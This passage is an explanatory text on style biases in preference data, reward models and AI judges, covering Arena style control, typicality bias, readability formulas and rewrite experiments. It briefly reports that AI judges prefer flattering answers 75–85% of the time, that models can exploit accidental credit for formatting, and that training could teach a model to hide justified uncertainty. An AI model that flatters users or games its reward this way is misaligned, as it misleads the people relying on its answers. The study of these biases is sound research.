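So far we could treat w as the weight on lists alone because the pairs differed in nothing else. Ordinary pairs usually differ in other ways too, and the data then leaves parts of the reward undetermined.

If we add 5 points to the score of every answer to the eggs question, the differences between scores stay the same, so the predicted choices do too. The optimum also stays the same, because the extra points cancel when we divide by Z. The only consequence of being able to shift scores this way is that a score means nothing on its own and can't be compared with a score for a different prompt.

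Correlated features cause more trouble, because comparisons can't tell detail from lists if the two always occur together. If annotators choose the detailed answer with a list 73% of the time, the total gap must be 1, but the fit can divide that point in any way:

| Weight on detail | Weight on lists | Predicted choice | Lists after training at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 73% | 65% |
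| 0 | 1 | 73% | over 99.9% |

(The last column assumes that the reference model's own lists are independent of detail.)

The three reward models would produce very different chatbots, because some answers during reinforcement learning will have a list without the extra detail. Zhang and colleagues add that a model can change its format much more easily than improve its content, so it can easily exploit any credit that lists receive by accident.

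Real data usually includes some pairs in which the two features don't occur together, and those pairs determine how training divides credit between the features. There may be few such pairs, and they may be unusual in other ways.

Comparing annotators with one another shows developers only how the annotators' biases differ, not how much bias they share. Suppose one annotator favours lists by 0.1 and another by 0.3. Lists might really improve answers by 0.2, with the annotators erring by 0.1 in opposite directions, or lists might add nothing and both annotators could be biased towards them. *BA-DPO* (2026), a version of DPO that estimates each annotator's bias, proves that the labels determine these biases only up to an offset common to all the annotators. The method uses the reference model to fix the offset, but a developer could instead set a requirement for the finished model's answers.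 Both approaches use something other than the comparisons to decide how much a shared preference should count.

### Typicality bias

People may also favour text simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* and argue that it is a major cause of mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving the same few answers when many would do. When they asked a chatbot five times for a joke about cars, it told the same one each time.

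Their argument draws on psychological findings that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. To measure how typical a text is, they use the probability that a pretrained model gives it, since pretraining fits the model to an enormous amount of ordinary writing. They then add a term for typicality to the reward:

> r = r_true + α × ln(reference probability)

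Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, and α measures how much annotators favour typical text. (The full version has a further noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels.) Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns the new term into a power of the reference probability:

> exp(r/β) = exp(r_true/β) × (reference probability)^(α/β)

The optimum multiplies this by the reference probability once more, which gives

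> new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true/β)

If α is above zero, the exponent is above 1, and raising probabilities to such a power widens the differences between them. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, but the reference model tells the first twice as often as the second. With α = 0, the ratio stays at 2 to 1, because answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities whatever the value of β, as GX-Chen and colleagues show. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3 and the ratio becomes 8 to 1. Typicality acts as a tie-breaker, so it should matter most for jokes, stories and other requests with many equally good answers. The same often applies to style, because several wordings of an answer may be equally useful.

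To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another base model, GLM 4.5. An answer that was more typical by one standard deviation had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher rating. In four further preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 54–62% of pairs. GPT-4 made the choices in one of these datasets, so not all of this evidence concerns people.

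The estimate of 0.57 uses the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 must be divided by the answer's length before it goes into the exponent. For answers of 200 tokens, α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. At β = 0.1 this gives an exponent of about 1.03, whereas substituting 0.57 directly would give 6.7. An exponent so close to 1 can still have a large effect, because the probabilities of whole answers differ enormously. By the same arithmetic as for lists, an advantage of 1.42 in the odds is raised to the tenth power at β = 0.1, which multiplies the odds by about 33. That figure depends on the same assumptions as the 65%.

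The identification problem also affects the estimate, because equally correct answers can differ in usefulness. A clear, relevant answer may be both more predictable and more helpful than a rambling one, in which case part of α measures quality that annotators were right to reward.

Even if the bias is real, other parts of training also reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, across 15 tasks. In the version that reasons before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed only another 4%. In the version that answers directly, the figures were 38% and 23%. Most of the loss therefore came before any training on preferences. Typicality bias may still have contributed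 indirectly, since other chat models wrote much of the fine-tuning data and the bias may already have made their answers less varied. Some of the lost variety also consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement.

However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning can increase or reduce the diversity of a model's outputs, depending on the model and the data.

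If AI judges make the comparisons, their preference for typical text also matters, and training might strengthen it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of small open models, using the model from each training stage both to write short stories and to judge pairs of them. The stories became more predictable, mostly during supervised fine-tuning, which made them 25% less surprising per token to an outside model in one family and 9% less in the other. When asked which story was better, no trained judge showed an increase of even one percentage point in its preference for the more predictable one in the main estimates. With only ten writing prompts, though, the data can't exclude an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Some judges may favour predictable text from the start, but training added little to that preference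 in these two families.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the chatbot for five jokes with their probabilities, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, so the trained models could still produce the less typical answers. The increase doesn't show why the models had stopped giving those answers, since the same request could help whether the cause was annotators' taste, the fine-tuning examples or the form of the objective.

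## What votes and preference datasets show

How much training strengthens a preference depends partly on how strong it was to begin with. Arena, the public voting site, has one of the largest records of people's choices. It hides the models' names until people have voted and ranks the models by the votes, so its operators wanted to know how much style contributed to a high rank.

### Style control on Arena

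In August 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. *Does style matter?*, a blog post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tested whether style explained these rankings.

Arena's ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, but gives one strength to each model instead of a score to each answer. LMSYS added four style features to the same regression:

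> ln(odds that A wins) = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headers + γ₄ × bold

Each feature compares the two answers in proportion to their total:

> feature = normalise((amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B))

A 20-token gap therefore matters little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02 before normalising) and much more between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). For the two egg answers, which have 56 and 40 words, the ratio is 0.17. For layout, the ratio reaches its maximum of 1 whenever only one answer has list items, so three bullet points against none count the same as thirty against none.

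The fit estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together. LMSYS ran it with different sets of features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Normalising puts the features on a comparable scale, but the post doesn't define the step, so we can only interpret the coefficients per normalised unit. Between equally strong models, an answer with a one-unit lead on length has 1.28 to 1 odds of winning (exp(0.249)), or a 56% win rate. A one-unit lead on lists gives 50.8%, and the same lead on headers or bold text gives slightly less. LMSYS concludes that length is the dominant style factor and the Markdown effects are secondary.

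The coefficient on lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so the coefficient then includes part of the effect of length.

Style control changed the order of several models, though the top one, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. (Models share a rank when the votes can't separate them.)

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
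|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for Markdown helped Claude 3 Opus far more than controlling for length, probably because its answers were plainer than its rivals', not just shorter. On the site's harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

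### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added tone and the number of emojis to the regression. A Gemini model read each conversation and classified the chatbot's tone on a five-step scale, ignoring the user's messages and how cheerful or gloomy the subject was. The researchers fitted the regression both with and without length and formatting:

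| Feature | With length and formatting | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |

The coefficient on length was 0.238, almost the same as in 2024. Voters tended to prefer friendly answers, but the advantage shrank when the regression included length and formatting, so friendly answers must also have differed in those ways. The number of emojis made almost no difference. After this adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

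Chen and colleagues also counted how often an answer with one tone beat an answer with another:

| Tone of the answer | Against very negative | Against negative | Against neutral | Against positive | Against very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
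| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Very negative answers beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time. The researchers suggest that some users asked for negativity, with prompts such as "Roast me", and voted for the chatbot that complied.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this is a raw win rate, with no adjustment for length, formatting or the strength of the models. Chen and colleagues observe that recent models seem more expressive than older ones. If the recent models also give better answers, enthusiastic answers will win more often even if voters don't care about tone.

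### Arena in 2026 and SEAL Showdown

Arena still uses this method. Its *FAQ* describes style control as additional features in the Bradley-Terry model but doesn't list them. The company, then named LMArena, also published the code that computes its style-controlled rankings.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the company made the ordinary formula the default again for ranking search-based answers, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it began counting votes from private chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same developer as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases as it does for style, by adding a term for each to the regression.

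Style preferences could also enter Arena's rankings through a reward model. In July 2026, Arena launched AutoEval, which scores new models before enough people have voted on them (*Product Changelog*, 2026). AutoEval uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes to predict people's choices, then applies Arena's usual ranking method to the predictions. Arena reports that this reward model is 8–10% more accurate at predicting people's choices than AI judges such as GPT-5. Some of that accuracy may come from learning voters' taste in layout and length. In the same month, Arena introduced a ranking that also considers answers' factual accuracy, which voters may not check.

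Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival ranking, reports similar preferences in a different setting. Its comparisons come from a chat application that occasionally interrupts a conversation to offer two answers, one from the model the person is already using and one from another. Most participants were casual users, and about 60% made three or fewer comparisons. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are again raw figures, and users could also declare a tie.

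Scale AI's regression includes the plain differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time, where Arena uses proportions. Because of this, and because the report doesn't give the coefficients, we can't compare the strength of the preferences on the two sites, but their direction is the same. Controlling for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, from first place to fourth. Controlling for Markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often sent plain text when other models sent formatted answers.

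Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a wait with careful thought. But a slower model may have spent the extra time reasoning, and the versions of Claude that reason before answering won more often on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time moved one of these, Claude Opus 4.1, from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, the adjustment also removed part of a real advantage in quality.

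### The same method for an AI judge

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had already used a regression of this kind to correct an AI judge. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. The regression has three terms:

> ln(odds of beating the baseline) = model term + length term + prompt term

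The prompt term allows for some prompts being harder than others. The length term is a coefficient multiplied by tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference). Because tanh flattens out at both ends, an answer that is already much longer gains little from another hundred words. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. This estimates how often the judge would have chosen the model's answers if the two answers in each comparison had been equally long.

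The correction made the test much harder to influence through length. Without it, when the baseline model was compared with its own usual answers, it won 22.9% of comparisons if told to be concise and 64.3% if told to give as much detail as possible. With the correction, it won 41.9% and 51.6%.

A developer could try to exploit the length correction by truncating the answers that a model got wrong. The wrong answers would then all be short, and the regression might attribute the model's failures to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore slightly penalise large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes failures to the model first.

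The length-corrected ranking also correlated more closely with Arena's (0.98 instead of 0.94), although the comparison covered only 38 models and the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. Arena didn't yet control for style, so its ranking still reflected voters' own preference for longer answers. The closer match therefore suggests only that the judge gave length more weight than voters did.

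*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang et al.) compared the preferred and rejected answers in several datasets. In about 50,000 Arena votes, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, a difference of 20%. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 picked the preferred answers, the averages were 325 and 239 words, a difference of 36%. People and GPT-4 both tended to choose answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger than people's. The exception was exclamation marks, which appeared in 18.5% of the answers that people preferred and 15.8% of those they rejected, compared with 23.3% and 21.8% for GPT-4.

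The two datasets contain different prompts and models, so the judge's preferences may not explain the whole difference. The judge's instructions may also matter. In UltraFeedback, another dataset labelled by GPT-4, preferred answers were only 13% longer than rejected ones and had slightly fewer exclamation marks. GPT-4 had to score each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, and the average score determined which answer counted as preferred. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these criteria reduced the influence of format on its scores.

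### Finding preferences without naming them first

All these analyses start with a list of features that someone already suspected of influencing preferences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead introduced a method that finds the features in the data, and applied it to seven preference datasets.

The method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning and style. It then subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does.

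At this point the features are only numbers, so the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs with high values for a feature and asked what distinguished the answers. It might reply "uses emojis". To check the description, a smaller model read 300 other pairs and marked which answer in each pair fitted the description better. The researchers discarded the feature if these marks matched the feature's values no better than chance.

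Finally, they tested whether each feature predicted people's choices, using a regression that also includes length:

> ln(odds that A wins) = α + β × feature + γ × (words in A − words in B)

They report the result as the change in an answer's win rate from when it has less of the feature than the other answer to when it has more, holding the difference in length constant.

The features capture much of what can be predicted about people's choices, but not all of it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.77 for a reward model that read the full text. In one dataset, annotators had written reasons for their choices. About 60% of these reasons matched at least one feature active in that pair of responses, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

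The first two steps don't use people's choices. They reveal what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the answers in a dataset differ enough for a choice to be informative. If both answers in every pair use headings, the dataset can't show whether people like headings, however many annotators it has. The regression then finds the expressed preferences, the differences that predict the choice.

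What a preference dataset shows about style depends on where its answers come from, as PRISM and Community Alignment illustrate. Annotators for both were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. Community Alignment used a single model, which wrote four answers at a time with instructions to express diverse values. Those answers differed more in what they recommended and had a fairly consistent style. A developer would therefore learn more about tone from PRISM.

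Across datasets, people generally chose direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. In Arena's data, Markdown formatting raised the win rate by 19 points. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points, although annotators disagreed more about this than about any other feature.

Preferences about tone differed much more. Informal language raised the win rate by 7 points on Reddit, where the data is comments and the votes they received, and Arena voters also liked it. In PRISM, where many conversations were about subjects such as abortion and religion, a neutral, formal tone gained 9 points, and informality was the most strongly disliked of the features the researchers compared across datasets. Jokes did well on Reddit and Arena but badly in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

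These differences make sense, since a joke that suits a Reddit thread may be unwelcome in a conversation about abortion. But developers often combine datasets to train a single reward model. If the prompt doesn't make clear which kind of conversation it belongs to, the model can only learn a compromise between the two sets of preferences.

A preference can also be too general for developers' purposes. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. The annotators may simply have wanted help when it was possible, but Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn to avoid expressing uncertainty even when it is justified.

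Once researchers have found a preference in a dataset, they can edit the data to change it. Arena voters strongly disliked refusals, which lost 31 points, often because the other chatbot had fulfilled a harmful request. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities did not measurably decline. Developers could use the same procedure to reduce an unwanted preference for headings.

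### Is the preference for formatting small or large?

LMSYS and Movva and colleagues both analysed votes from Arena. LMSYS found that a one-unit increase in lists adds 0.8 points to the win rate, while Movva and colleagues found that Markdown adds 19. Several differences between the analyses help explain the gap.

The two figures use different units. Movva and colleagues' feature combines headings, lists and bold text, and their 19 points cover the whole change from having less Markdown than the other answer to having more. For a closer comparison, we can add up LMSYS's three Markdown coefficients, which gives 0.074, and move an answer from one unit behind the other answer to one unit ahead on all three features. Its win rate then rises by about 4 points, or by about 10.5 with the larger coefficients from the regression that left out length.

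Movva and colleagues controlled for length using the raw difference in word count, which treats 20 extra words the same in a short answer as in a long one. If extra words matter more when an answer is short, this control removes only part of the effect of length, and some of the rest may appear in the regression as an effect of formatting.

They also didn't adjust for which model wrote each answer. If stronger models use more Markdown, some of the 19 points reflect the quality of their answers. LMSYS's regression includes each model's strength, but if a model formats every answer heavily, the effect of its formatting is hard to separate from its strength. The estimate of formatting's effect therefore has to come from models whose layout varies between prompts.

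Movva and colleagues also used different votes, taken from later releases of Arena data, and removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Style may matter more in the remaining questions because voters can't choose by checking which answer is right.

The difference would matter in training. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a change of 19 points corresponds to people choosing the formatted one about 60% of the time, whereas LMSYS's three coefficients together imply about 52%. If a reference model formats 20% of its answers and β is 0.1, the calculation used earlier for lists shows that training would raise that share to 92% at the 60% rate and to 34% at the 52% rate.

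Which figure to use depends on the purpose. LMSYS's is better for ranking models, because it is meant to separate a model's strength from its style. A reward model isn't given the names of the models that wrote the answers, so it may learn an effect closer in size to Movva and colleagues' larger figure. How close depends on whether it can detect better content directly. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that doesn't cause people's choices.

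### When longer answers are also better

Even a regression with every adjustment described here can't show that people choose an answer because it is long. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question. An answer that explains its steps is longer than one that gives only the result, but it may also be more accurate and easier to check. The regression attributes to length any advantage that the model's overall strength doesn't explain, including the value of the explanation. If voters wanted the explanation, style control lowers a model's score for providing it.

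Comparing models of similar strength can reduce this problem. In a personal blog post, Liu (2026) analysed about 98,000 Arena votes using 11 features of style, such as word count, bullet points and hedging. The coefficient on word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when the two models' overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Much of the apparent preference for length could therefore come from stronger models writing longer answers. Style still predicted the winner of these close contests slightly better than chance, with a score of 0.585 against 0.5 for guessing.

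The evidence doesn't support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched. A score of 0.585 leaves most of the choices unexplained. Models that win equally often overall can also give answers of very different quality to a particular prompt, and the better answer may be longer because it covers something the other missed.

Style can also be a sign of how well an answer fits the question. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question, so the annotators seem to have rejected irrelevant advice rather than environmentalism. Similarly, plain paragraphs might lose because they often appear in answers that don't fit the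 request, even if readers have no objection to paragraphs.

More votes of the same kind wouldn't separate the effects of style and quality, just as they wouldn't separate those of lists and detail. LMSYS therefore proposed randomised trials of length and Markdown.

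## Experiments that change only the style

A randomised trial of style needs matched pairs of answers that say the same thing but differ in one style feature. If people still prefer the answer with the list, the list must be the reason. The two egg answers differ in several features at once, so testing each one would take a separate pair.

Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite existing answers. But a model told to change one thing often changes others. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, asked recent models for five versions of the answer to each of 98 science questions, in increasingly complex language, from a version for college students to one for senior researchers. DeepSeek-V3.1 made the text longer at every step for 99% of the questions. Even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised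 the share of unfamiliar words at every step for only 46% of them. Someone who used such versions to study the effect of jargon could easily measure the effect of length instead.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, introduced a correction for these side effects. They tested it on a feature that shouldn't matter at all, whether a film review begins with a vowel. In one version of the test, they misspelt 30% of the words, but only in the reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite every review so that a vowel at the start became a consonant, or the reverse, and to change nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the typos anyway. A reward model gave these scores to one of the reviews:

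| Version | First word | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | Great | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | It | No | −5.6 |

If we compare the original with the first rewrite, beginning with a vowel seems to cost 2 points. The typos are the more likely cause. Reber and colleagues therefore compare the two rewritten versions, which are both free of typos, and the difference is zero. In general:

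> effect of a feature = average of (score of the rewritten version with it − score of the rewritten version without it)

As the researchers misspelt more words, the measured penalty for vowels grew in the comparison with a single rewrite but stayed near zero in the comparison between two rewrites.

The method gives the right average if two conditions hold. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the change, and they must affect the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the feature. Correcting typos meets the first condition, because GPT-4o does it in both directions. Changing the length often doesn't, since the simplest way to lengthen or shorten an answer is to add or cut details. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which uses this method, the short version says that regular exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress.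 The long version adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day, suggests jogging or cycling, and mentions the hormone cortisol. Someone who prefers the long version may be choosing it for the added information rather than its length.

Adding lists to answers that lack them can have a different effect from removing lists that a model wrote. Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately and then average them.

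For several leading reward models, the method gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than a simple comparison of the scores of long and short answers. The paper suggests that much of the reported length bias in reward models comes from features that vary along with length. Votes on Arena had already given reason to suspect that the same is true of people's apparent preference for longer answers.

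### Removing one pattern at a time

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues used a simpler design. They had small open models answer prompts from Arena, picked out answers that contained a particular pattern, such as bold text, and removed it. This gave them 200 pairs for each pattern. They then counted how often GPT-4 Turbo and six open models preferred the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo and four of the others:

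| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% |

A model indifferent to a pattern would score close to 50%. With 200 pairs, chance alone could move the result by about 7 points either way, so ArmoRM shows no clear preference about lists or emojis. The other models mostly show clear preferences, but they don't agree. Training a chatbot with Skywork-Critic would reward emojis, while training it with FsfairX would penalise them. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to reduce several biases, favours lists more often than the original.

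These percentages measure how consistently a model prefers a pattern, but they are a poor measure of how strongly it does. As with best-of-N sampling, a tiny bonus in a reward model's score decides every comparison between otherwise equal answers, but it would rarely outweigh a difference in content. However, Zhang and colleagues report cases in which GPT-4 preferred a worse answer with better formatting, so its preference for formatting is sometimes strong enough to outweigh quality.

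The test also removes patterns only from answers whose writers chose to use them. Many of the lists therefore probably suited the question, and a judge could reasonably prefer them for that reason. This justification is weaker for emoji and bold phrases. Only the plain versions were edited, so any awkward sentence left by the editing counted against them.

### Where people and models part

To tell whether a model's preference is a bias, researchers need people's choices on the same pairs of answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* collected them for five features: length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote the answers to exaggerate the feature, and rewrote them again to remove it. For flattery, the questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Three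 people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted. The researchers recruited paid participants in the United States and Britain for four of the features, but judged vagueness themselves because the questions were about language research.

The researchers compared these choices with those of four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset. People and reward models favoured structure equally, with the reward models choosing the more structured version 89.5% of the time. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The reward models also chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, considerably more often than the researchers did.

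Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time.

Reward models and people can prefer a feature at similar overall rates and still disagree about individual pairs. On flattery, the reward models' rate was only a little below people's, yet they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs. If people choose flattery half the time, a model whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree on 50%. On structure, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 12.6% of the pairs, but two unrelated judges who each chose the structured version 89.5% of the time would disagree on only about 19%. So the reward models had learned that people like structure, but had learned much less about when people don't. On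 jargon, they disagreed on more than half the pairs, which is no better than chance.

The result for jargon also shows why votes can mislead. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. In the matched pairs, people usually rejected the answer with more jargon. One explanation is that technical terms in ordinary answers tend to come with expertise or detail, which people like, and that the reward models learned to favor the terms as well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also suggests that a feature is more noticeable when nothing else differs. But the rewriting exaggerated the jargon. In one example, a sentence about healthy blood pressure and body weight became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". People who dislike that may not mind a few useful technical terms.

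The human figures are also rough. For length, the annotators' agreement rate of 71.9% implies that all three agreed on only about one pair in six, so another three people might have reached a different majority on many pairs. For structure, the paper's appendix gives the wrong instruction for the second rewrite, an instruction to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but it makes the result harder to check. People's strong preference for structure also contrasts with the choices of Soumik's two annotators, who chose Markdown 57% of the time. "More structured" may have meant better organised as well as formatted differently.

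### The words that models overuse

Style preferences can be about individual words. Chatbots are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tested whether annotators' choices could be responsible.

They first had the base and tuned chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the tuned model used it 51.4 times. The rate for "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. They then gave each word a score based on its increase.

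For the experiment, the tuned model wrote hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded versions containing words such as "realm" that readers might recognise as signs of AI. For each abstract, they paired the versions with the highest and lowest total scores, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences. The two versions had almost the same average length, 105 and 104 words.

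Of 4,039 ratings, 52.4% favoured the version with the higher score. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, gives the same 52.4%, but they tested whether that figure differs from zero rather than from 50%, the relevant comparison. From the reported figures, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 56%, which includes 50%. The experiment therefore suggests a slight preference for the higher-scoring version but doesn't establish one.

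The ratings came from 213 of the 400 people recruited. Juzek and Ward excluded 158 for failing two hidden instructions to click a particular button, 18 for answering too fast on at least five pairs, and 11 for completing too few. None of these checks depends on which abstract a person preferred, so excluding 47% of participants is unlikely to have created the preference. People who click at random would only have pulled the result towards 50%. The exclusions do limit what we can infer from the experiment about real annotation, where some annotators also hurry. A hurried reader might rely more on impressive words than a careful one, or might not notice them.

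Technology companies often hire annotators in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere where English is widely used. Nine in ten were from Africa, and the average age was 30. This brings the experiment closer to actual training than a sample of American readers would. But the experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the preference, if real, is specific to a region or age group or would appear in anyone skimming an unfamiliar medical abstract.

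A slight preference might still have a large effect after training. By the arithmetic used earlier for lists, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of the preferred version by about 2.6 at β = 0.1. That is far less than the increase in "nuanced", and the 52.4% applies to all the differences between two abstracts, not to a single word. Participants leaned slightly against "nuanced". They chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained the word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it gives some reason to look for causes other than annotators' taste. The tuned model could also have picked up the words from its example answers, although Juzek and Ward consider this unlikely.

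### Readability formulas

None of these experiments tested whether readers understood the version they preferred. The cheapest way to estimate how easy a text is to read is a formula. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached, uses only the average length of sentences and words:

> grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

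"Hard-boiled eggs keep for about a week in the refrigerator" has 10 words and 16 syllables, which gives a grade of 7.2. Replacing "refrigerator" with "fridge" removes four syllables and lowers the grade to 2.5, although hardly anyone who understands one word would struggle with the other. The formula is meant for longer passages, where a single word matters less, but it still doesn't distinguish familiar long words from obscure ones. Shuffling the words within each sentence would also leave the grade unchanged. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey of automatic measures of text quality, warns that such formulas can mislead.

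*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with readers' ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, the measure researchers in this field use most, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings. The best formula, which checks words against a list of familiar ones, reached 0.37. Readers rated one summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease on average, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above. The summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explained it as a very serious lung disease. The formulas penalised the long words and did not account for the explanation.

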